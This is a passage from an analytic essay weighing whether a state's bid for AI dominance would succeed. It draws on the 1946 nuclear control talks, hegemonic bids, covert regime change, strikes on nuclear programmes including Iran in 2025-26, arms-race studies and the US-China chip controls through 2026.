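- The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.
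- The hotline of 1963 gave the White House and the Kremlin a direct link.
- The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also of 1963, ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged most countries to do without nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

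These agreements achieved a good deal. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only six had tested one by then. The agency also revived part of the 1946 idea, although it inspects plants that governments own, an arrangement Oppenheimer's board had thought too weak. In 1972 the two superpowers signed their first limits on strategic weapons, and the foreword to a congressional study of the Baruch Plan, available from govinfo, expressed hope that the costly competition might be nearing its end.

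If this reading is right, the failure of 1946 led to a standoff that the world could live with and slowly improve. Failure might even have been better than success, because an authority with automatic punishments could have started the war it was meant to prevent. Had inspectors reported a secret Soviet plant in 1948, the United States would have had to either attack or admit that it would not enforce the punishments.

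The hopeful reading has two weaknesses. First, the benefits came late. The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban crisis, and the first limits on strategic weapons came 26 years after Baruch's speech. The world had to survive the intervening years, and the warhead count kept rising long after the treaties began. Second, people can study the question only in a world where deterrence held. If Kennedy's estimate for 1962 was about right, the chance of a good outcome was at one point little better than even, so that outcome is weaker evidence that the standoff was safe than it seems.

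It is also unclear whether the stalled plan deserves credit for any of these agreements. If the arms race would have happened without the plan, so would the deterrence and the treaties that followed. In that case, the hopeful reading affects how we should judge the nuclear standoff more than how we should judge the plan.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

Anyone who tried to control advanced AI would face some of the problems of 1946. A leader would have to decide when to give up its advantage, and its rivals would have to decide when to let inspectors in. Governments would again hope for a technical way to separate safe uses from dangerous ones, and as with denatured fuel, they might base a treaty on it before anyone knew whether it worked.

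Secrets may also leak again, as they did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a technical account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and make clear what people could safely reveal. He also believed, wrongly, that the report would help the Soviets little. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet scientists still needed four years of enormous industrial effort after Hiroshima to build their own bomb. A thief who copied a finished AI system, however, might be able to run it almost at once, given enough chips.

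Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between early nuclear technology and AI. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI and would have to be part of any agreement. AI has far more civilian uses, so restricting it would mean giving up more. Dangerous AI work can look much like ordinary AI work, whereas uranium mines, enrichment plants and nuclear tests are hard to hide. The negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a world war and had seen what two bombs did to two cities. Governments may have to agree on AI before anything comparable has happened. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single case, in which one shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

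The most important difference is that a stalemate over AI might be less stable than the nuclear one. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, the value of its arsenal levels off, and more warheads add little to its safety. This let the superpowers tolerate each other's arsenals and eventually agree to limit them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI levels off in the same way. If each improvement still promised an advantage over the other side, a standoff after a failed AI bid would lack the feature that made the nuclear standoff survivable, unless nuclear weapons continued to deter the state with the better AI, as Fearon expects.

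## What large samples of past cases show

The atomic negotiations of 1946 are a single case, but political scientists have studied many cases in which states tried to dominate their neighbours, overthrew foreign governments, bombed weapons programmes they feared or entered arms races. A protective bid could involve all four. Nobody collected these cases with AI in mind, but they give some idea of how often attempts to control other states fail and what tends to follow.

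### Whether other states unite against the strongest

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state comes close to dominating the rest, the others will ally to stop it. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, Levy and Thompson (2002) complained that scholars had rarely tested this systematically. They compared the strongest state's share of military power with the alliances that other great powers formed against it over five centuries. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) reported that the great powers regularly united against a land power that was close to dominating Europe, but not against a leading land power that was weaker than that. If AI follows this pattern, a bidder might meet little organised resistance at first and a great deal just as it was about to succeed.

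Historians usually count five bids for mastery of Europe: those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany's in each of the world wars. None brought lasting control. Five failures are too few to show that success was very unlikely. If each bid had had a 45 per cent chance of success, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that all five failed (0.55⁵). The record is hard to reconcile with a success rate much above one half, but it is consistent with almost any lower rate.

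In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that leading sea powers, such as Britain in the nineteenth century, faced opposing alliances far less often than leading land powers did. Greater concentrations of power at sea led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and other great powers were more likely to join the leader than to oppose it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

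A country with the best AI could resemble either kind of power. If it mostly sold AI services, other states might prefer to be its customers and allies. A guardian that inspected foreign laboratories without permission would intrude on other states' territory, much as a land power does. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies falls between the two, since it offers its members chips and protection but wants to change how some outsiders govern.

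Critics object that the results depend on what counts as uniting against a threat. Austria, Prussia and Russia spent years allied with Napoleon before they joined to defeat him. Their behavior in 1813 seems to confirm balance-of-power theory, but in 1810 they seemed to be making terms with the strongest state out of fear. A reviewer of four scholarly books on the theory concluded in a 2009 Duck of Minerva blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that its stronger versions were untenable given the evidence in those books.

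### Places where one power won

Europe may also be an unusual place to test the theory. In 2007 William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight other international systems spanning more than 2,000 years, including those of the ancient Near East, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, and China before its unification. Domination by one power was roughly as common as a balance among several. Threatened states relied on others to do the fighting, disagreed about who was most dangerous, and were slow to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong.

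The kingdom of Qin conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had often formed alliances against it, but Qin had broken these up with bribes and separate deals. This counts against expecting a bid for control to stall because its victims will cooperate. Yet the Qin dynasty collapsed in rebellion about 15 years after its victory. Wohlforth and colleagues found that a conqueror's ability to govern what it had taken strongly affected how far its domination could spread, and a guardian would need that ability too.

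None of these conquerors faced a rival with nuclear weapons, so their victories are weak evidence against Fearon's argument that an AI leader could not overpower a nuclear state. They are better evidence against the assumption that fear alone will produce an effective coalition.

The United States after the Cold War is a more recent exception. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry noted in *America Unrivaled*, a 2002 collection he edited, that the country accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's military research spending. Despite this enormous lead in developing weapons, the other major powers did not form a military alliance against the United States.

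Ikenberry's explanation is that the United States had restrained its own power. *After Victory* (2001) compared the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A victorious state can dominate the losers and its weaker allies, leave them to themselves, or build institutions that limit how it uses its power. Building institutions takes away some of the victor's freedom, but it makes others more willing to accept its leadership and helps it keep some advantages after its relative power declines. After 1945 the United States built NATO, which gave its allies regular ways to influence American policy. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at restraining themselves in this way because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

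If Ikenberry is right, a leader in AI could reduce the commitment problem by accepting rules that are hard to leave. Sceptics reply that America's allies stayed close to it because they feared the Soviet Union, or because American armies were an ocean away. NATO survived the Soviet collapse, which supports his view, but Russia and China have since rearmed and moved closer together, so opposition may only have been slow to form. The allies also kept their own laws and armies, and some kept nuclear weapons, so American leadership was much less frightening than a demand to inspect every laboratory would be.

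### Defeat and stalemate

The institutions Ikenberry describes were built after victories. When a would-be hegemon loses a war completely, the winners can disarm it and write new rules. When its bid stalls, it and its rivals keep their weapons, and nobody can impose a settlement. Most of the European bids ended in defeat after enormous wars, so they are poor evidence of what happens after a bid stalls.

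Two of these bids ended less decisively. Louis XIV made peace in 1713 and 1714 with most of France's strength intact and his grandson on the Spanish throne, and Britain, his main enemy, became France's ally in 1716. Germany surrendered in 1918 before its enemies had occupied most of the country, and it began a worse war 21 years later. Both outcomes had many causes, including Louis's death in 1715 and the Depression of the 1930s. Harm after an incomplete defeat can therefore range from very little to the worst war in history, and much of it seems to depend on what the next government wants.

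### Overthrowing foreign governments

Attempts to replace a foreign government provide a larger sample, and the failed ones look more like stalled bids for dominance. The target usually survives and knows who tried to remove it, and the attacker remains as strong as before.

Much of this research covers only successful removals. Downes and Monten, in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, compared countries whose leaders a foreign state had removed with similar countries where this had not happened. On average, intervention did little to make countries more democratic, and American interventions did no better than those of other democracies. Democracy was more likely to follow where the intervener built new institutions in a country that was already rich, socially homogeneous or experienced in democracy, like West Germany after 1945. Weak and poor countries, which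 are the easiest to overthrow, are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, praised Downes and Monten's data on 107 removals since 1816 but objected that their definition leaves out many relevant cases. It excludes failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola in the 1980s, and some apparent successes, such as American pressure on El Salvador to hold fairer elections. In a simple comparison, efforts to build institutions are clearly associated with democracy. When Downes and Monten compared only similar countries, the association fell to the edge of statistical significance, and Peceny suspected that a broader sample might have changed the result. Because the data include only successful removals, they cannot show how often attempts fail.

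For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke searched American archives for every US attempt to overthrow a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, and found 64 covert operations and six open ones. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) report in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of the book, that 39 per cent of the covert operations replaced their targets, compared with 66 per cent of the open ones. Those figures amount to 25 successes out of 64 and four out of six. With only six open attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 22 to 96 per cent.

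The success rate of covert operations varied widely by target. The first 18 operations that O'Rourke calls "offensive", meaning that they aimed to overthrow a hostile government, often one in the Soviet camp, all failed. The first success came when American-backed rebels took power in Afghanistan after the Soviet withdrawal. About half of the operations against weaker states that might become a threat, or that lay within America's sphere of influence, replaced the government. Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (2025) that operations that relied on armed dissidents toppled the government only about 10 per cent of the time. A protective bid would have to overcome strong and hostile states, so the 18 failures are more relevant than the average for all covert operations.

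The United States started 15 offensive operations in 1949 and 1950. Although 13 of them had failed by 1956, it started three more between 1958 and 1961. In the last decade of the Cold War it began 16 covert operations of all kinds, and six succeeded. Ryan Grauer, who reviewed O'Rourke's book, thinks this record is hard to reconcile with its claim that leaders chose rationally. O'Rourke answers that a secret attempt demands so little that even a poor chance of success seems worth taking. This reasoning would hardly justify a bid to control the world, which would be expensive and hard to hide. But the record does suggest that a government can watch many similar attempts fail without becoming more cautious.

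The surviving governments were considerably more likely than comparable ones to threaten or use force against the United States. They also moved further from it in their United Nations votes and foreign policies, and were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. In a passage of the book quoted in The Austrian, a libertarian magazine, O'Rourke explains that America's role in most of the failed operations did not stay secret.

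Successful removals didn't reliably improve relations either. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) finds, according to its summary, that imposed regime change damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Nearly half of the leaders installed by outsiders later lost power by force. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), which covers two centuries of cases, finds more civil wars after regime change and no reduction in conflict between the intervener and its target. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* gives Downes's figure for civil war within ten years as a third of all cases, but an earlier essay by Downes, excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, put it at more than 40 per cent.

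The strongest objection to these comparisons is that governments don't choose their targets at random, which creates a selection effect. Suppose the United States tried to overthrow 100 hostile governments, 50 strong and 50 weak. Whether or not it tried, each strong government would have a 30 per cent chance of a military clash with the United States over the next ten years, and each weak one a 10 per cent chance. If the operations overthrew 40 weak governments and 10 strong ones, the survivors would be 40 strong and 10 weak, and 26 per cent of them would clash with the United States. Without any operations, the average for all 100 would have been 20 per cent, so failed attempts would seem to cause more conflict even though they had caused none.

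O'Rourke reduces this problem by adjusting for measurable differences between countries, but nobody can measure everything that made American officials see one government as an enemy. The harm is also plausible because a government that has just survived a plot has reason to resent whoever was behind it. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than any estimate of its size.

Another weakness of the studies of long-term results is how they measure success. In *Taking the Gamble*, Fearon doubts that whether an imposed leader survives, or whether power changes hands regularly, is a good measure of whether an intervention served American interests. A government might consider its goal met if a dangerous neighbour spent ten years in chaos. That would not satisfy a protective bidder, because it is hard to keep track of laboratories in a country at war with itself.

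### Bombing nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear sites resemble those that a frightened rival, or a bidder whose lead is slipping, might make on an AI project. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested which conditions made this more likely. Fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to deter governments. A government was more likely to consider or carry out an attack if it thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

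A protective bidder should find this worrying, because the more its rivals fear it, the less its threats of retaliation may deter them. But the study combines attacks with plans for attacks, so it may miss whatever stops a government at the last moment. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several such moments:

- President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs.
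- In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant, and Washington did not respond positively.
- Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute.

In his account, the United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India held back partly because it feared condemnation. The expected consequences may therefore matter little to whether a government considers an attack, but a good deal to whether it goes ahead.

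Almost every attack in Fuhrmann's history hit a country without nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991, but they landed far from it. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not. This record supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a military attack on an AI project is unlikely when the target country has nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about whether such a project would be attacked with computer viruses.

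The 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 usually delayed the target's programme somewhat. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, while wartime attacks were less effective because bombers missed or nobody knew where the important sites were. The most successful raids came long before the target was close to a weapon. Selection again makes the effect hard to judge, since a programme in its early stages might have failed on its own, and attackers prefer targets that one raid can cripple. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single site, whereas Fuhrmann listed six in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

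### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said the attack had saved Israel from another Holocaust, and advocates of preventive strikes have cited it ever since as proof that such strikes work.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer re-examined the case using new Iraqi sources. The reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience they would need if Iraq later obtained a more suitable reactor, not to make plutonium for a weapon. She argues that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed and forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

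Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in money and scientists for Iraq's nuclear programme. The programme ended only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter also doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium.

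Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq never got a bomb. Even without the raid, Saddam might also have started a weapons programme later in the 1980s, during the war with Iran, when he would have had a working reactor and more experienced staff. The Iraqi sources are good evidence of what the government intended in 1981 but weaker evidence of what it would have done by 1990. Still, the order of events closely matches the fear about stalled bids, because a raid meant to keep Iraq from getting a bomb gave it a reason to seek one.

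Syria reacted differently when Israel bombed its unfinished reactor at al Kibar in 2007. It bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that is close to making its own nuclear fuel might give up or speed up. One that has mastered the whole process, as Iran had, may speed up, especially if its leaders had not yet agreed to build a weapon. She also warns that strikes push programmes underground and can give outsiders a false sense of security.

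### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States tested that warning when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that the bombing destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two. By that November, inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities that were not hit, but none of the seven that were.

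Diplomatic pressure made inspectors' access worse. When the IAEA's board called on Iran to cooperate fully, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

At the end of February 2026, about eight months after the first strikes, Israel and the United States began a much larger air war. In early June the IAEA issued *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its first report on Iran since the day before that war began. Three months of fighting had produced no major change in the agency's assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026), and the agency was still asking what had happened to the uranium. Later that month Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge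 needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon and that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the pledge would need "very strong" verification.

That verification had not begun by late November. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough material for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. In September Grossi told the board that his agency had been unable to carry out its duties at Iran's declared nuclear facilities and had lost track of the uranium more than a year earlier, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Murphy noted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that no inspector had entered the bombed sites since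 June 2025.

The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by a good deal, and Iran has not tested a weapon. Defenders of the attacks could reasonably call this a success, at least for now. But the attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme than before. They cannot tell whether Iran has sped up, as Braut-Hegghammer feared, or given up, so the evidence supports her warning about hidden programmes better than her prediction of a faster one. Iran had already restricted inspections in 2021, after the United States left an earlier nuclear agreement, so the attacks did not cause all the damage to inspections.

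A bidder that sabotaged a rival's AI project might likewise be able to count the wrecked data centres by satellite but not know where the surviving staff and copies of the software had gone.

### Whether arms races lead to war

A stalled bid may leave an arms race behind, and much of its harm therefore depends on whether arms races cause wars. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent). Of the other 71, three became wars (4 per cent).

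This result did not hold up well. Wallace had counted the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of states, so a war that contributed ten pairs would look like ten independent confirmations. Other scholars who recounted the wars and measured arms races differently found a much weaker link, and some found none.

Susan Sample reanalyzed the data in the 1990s to find out why the results disagreed. She concluded that disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars when both sides had been building up their forces, after allowing for other causes. The link held before 1945 and largely disappeared afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. If so, the older cases make an arms race between today's nuclear powers look more dangerous than it is, unless AI undermines nuclear deterrence.

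These studies began with disputes, so they left out arms races in which no dispute occurred, including any that deterred both sides from starting one. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by starting with a list of rival states and looking for arms races among them, whether or not the rivals had clashed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

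That answers the objection about missing cases, but two governments that expect to fight will arm for that reason, so the weapons may be a symptom of the danger rather than a cause of it. No statistical study can fully separate these explanations. The evidence suggests that an arms buildup after a stalled bid would add some risk beyond the hostility that produced it, but nobody has established how much for nuclear powers.

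### From past cases to a bid with AI

Taken at face value, the four groups of cases suggest these rough ranges:

| Cases | How often the attempt failed | Harm after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bids for hegemony | From about half the time in world history to every time in modern Europe | From an alliance within three years to a second world war |
| Covert regime change | 61 per cent overall, from about half against weak states to nearly all against hostile ones | More military clashes, civil wars and mass killings, by an uncertain amount |
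| Surprise attacks on nuclear programmes | Two of three (Iraq and Iran, but not Syria) left the danger in place | From a loss of inspections to a tenfold larger programme |
| Arms races | Not measured | From little extra risk of war since 1945 to about 20 times the risk in Wallace's count |

The figure for world history is especially rough, because Wohlforth and colleagues measured how often one power dominated a system, not how many bids it took. In the nuclear row, any attack that left a serious danger in place counts as a failure, which is a harsh standard for a raid that may have been meant to delay the danger by a few years.

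None of these figures is a base rate for AI. A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, and scholars have no agreed way to decide which cases are similar in the ways that matter. In the earlier worked example, catastrophe alone adds 4 points of existential risk, so if partial failure does no harm, a bid needs about a 27 per cent chance of success to break even. Covert operations against hostile states have succeeded much less often than that and open interventions much more often, so the choice of comparison cases can reverse the verdict on a bid.

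Technology could also change the odds in either direction. Qin's rivals had decades to copy its reforms, whereas a sudden breakthrough in AI might leave rivals no time to respond. But a bidder facing Russia or China would risk a nuclear war, which the United States did not when it overthrew the government of Grenada in 1983.

The harm in these samples is even harder to convert into d, the existential risk that a partial failure adds, because scholars counted wars, coups and missing inspectors, and none of the cases ended in human extinction. Suppose a stalled bid raised the chance of a war between great powers from 20 to 30 per cent, and one such war in ten would end in existential catastrophe. The extra wars would add at most 1 percentage point to d. In the worked example, d has to reach 4.4 points to cancel the gain, so if war were the only source of added risk, the bid would have to raise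 the chance of war by at least 44 points. The historical samples can help estimate how much a stalled bid changes the chance of war, but not what share of those wars would end in existential catastrophe.

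## What the US–China contest over AI shows so far

The United States and China are competing hard over AI, but neither government has made a bid for a singleton. American policy aims to keep China short of the computing power that advanced AI needs, but the US government has not claimed a right to inspect foreign laboratories or to stop other countries from building AI. It also allows China to buy some fairly good American chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States wanted to reduce its economic risks from China without cutting ties, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

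The contest is still useful evidence, because anyone seeking dominance in AI would probably use the same means. Amodei's proposed coalition would deny chips to authoritarian countries. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States should deny advanced computing to China and its allies as broadly as possible to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. If the present, milder policy has already done lasting harm, a bid for control would probably do more. If it has done little, that is only weakly reassuring, because a demand to inspect every Chinese laboratory would be far more threatening than a shortage of chips.

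### A call for another Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made the closest thing to an official proposal for a bid. Its top recommendation, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to offer AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority. It did not say what the United States should do to other countries once it had AGI, and it offered little public evidence that China had a similar programme.

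The US government has so far relied mostly on private companies instead. In January 2025 President Trump backed Stargate, a private plan for data centres whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. By July 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, spending on Stargate lagged well behind the announced plans. The government's own Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project at the launch, but it is not a race to AGI.

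A foreign government cannot easily tell which American recommendations will become policy, so the Commission's recommendation could have provoked a Chinese crash programme even though Washington did not follow it. There is little public evidence that it did. In August 2025 China's State Council published an "AI+" plan that focused on spreading existing AI through industry and public services. A secret programme would not appear in such a plan, but the episode suggests that talk of a race is not enough to start one.

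### Four years of chip controls

Training a large AI model means dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data, along with tools for making advanced chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

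Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, responded by designing versions for China with slower links. A year later the department stopped using link speed as a test and banned these chips too, so Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department added limits on the fast memory that AI chips need.

The widest controls never took effect. In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips freely, most other countries faced a cap, and China, Russia and a few others stayed barred. The rule also required licences to export the most powerful closed AI models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

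Policy then changed direction several times. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license the stronger H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

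By then the administration was tightening the rules again. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to close this gap. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and takes effect after 90 days. The department acted days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving a former executive of a Singapore data-centre business, so domestic politics may explain the timing better than any plan to outpace China. That week Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, even those it had permission to sell, according to Bloomberg's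 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

These reversals do not look like a steady campaign for control. They also give China little reason to depend on American chips even when it can buy them, because the next policy change could cut off the supply. This is a small version of the commitment problem in the game models.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Stanford's *AI Index* found that the best American models' lead on a popular leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers, shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a wider set of tests, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Parrack more recently estimated a similar gap of a few months, but also credits the United States with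 about nine times as much computing power.

US chip controls seem to have limited the amount of computing in China more than the quality of its best models. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and reportedly cost under $6 million to train. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first set of controls. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly also trained on the outputs of Western models, which would be one of the cheap ways of catching up that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

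Defenders of the controls can reply that China might have caught up completely without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened. But the seven-month lead is less than a third of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner's plan requires. If nine times as much computing produces a lead of only months, a protective bidder would need either a much larger computing advantage or a breakthrough that China could not copy.

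China's chipmakers are further behind than its model developers. In June 2025, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Nvidia sells several million a year, and its best chips are considerably more powerful.

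Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls have helped Huawei and its competitor Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. He writes for investors, who care more about sales than military power. Bessent, by contrast, says China has ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". Both could be right, since a protected market can help an industry grow for years before it catches up.

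Even supporters of denial expect its effects to fade. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could achieve the longer figure. Taken literally, this would leave between a quarter and half of the present leverage after ten years. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these estimates, so some caution about the numbers is warranted. In any case, a bidder that relied on chips would have to win before the leverage ran out, and would face a more self-sufficient rival if it stalled.

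### Chips that went missing

A guardian that used chips to control everyone's AI would need to know where the chips were, and the United States often does not. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's data, restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips, more than Huawei planned to make in 2026. They could fill five data centres the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was one of the world's largest in 2025 with about 200,000 chips, though smugglers may have scattered them among many small buyers.

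The estimate comes from a single firm, but other evidence is consistent with it. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with lying to Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted chips would go. They also cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders, which found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to access restricted chips through cloud services.

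*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia has responded by promising to require companies that rent out its chips to check who their users are and where they are located. Better checks would make it easier to deny chips to China. They could also confirm a suspicion that China's internet regulator raised with Nvidia in July 2025, that American chips might contain hidden ways to track them or switch them off.

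### Which quarrel caused which response

China has answered American pressure with limits of its own, mostly on minerals. The best known concern rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in products from electric cars to missiles. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. But the United States and China also quarrel over tariffs and Taiwan, and blaming every Chinese measure on AI policy would exaggerate the cost of the chip controls. The order of events helps to separate them:

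| Chinese step | What happened just before | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on gallium and germanium, metals used in chips (July 2023) | The Netherlands, under American pressure, restricted sales of chipmaking machines | Chip controls |
| Suspension of nuclear arms control talks (July 2024) | American arms sales to Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | New American chip controls, one day earlier | Chip controls |
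| Licences for exporting seven rare earths (April 2025) | Steep new American tariffs, two days earlier | Trade |
| Much wider rare-earth licences (October 2025) | The United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Chip controls and trade together |

In the last step, China copied an American method by claiming the right to license some goods that foreign companies made abroad if they contained even traces of its rare earths. The United States similarly restricts foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A few weeks later, the two governments agreed to suspend both the wider licences and the extended blacklist for a year. In September 2026 they endorsed extending that truce, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

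Timing is imperfect evidence, because a government can prepare a measure for years and then wait for an excuse. China also began trying to make its own chips long before the US export controls. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The controls probably sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway. They gave Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia, a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

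### Europe hedges

The chip controls affected countries that had no part in the dispute. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, only ten of the European Union's 27 members could have bought American AI chips without limit. The others, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced caps. The European Commission objected at once, arguing that it was in America's interest to let the whole Union buy freely.

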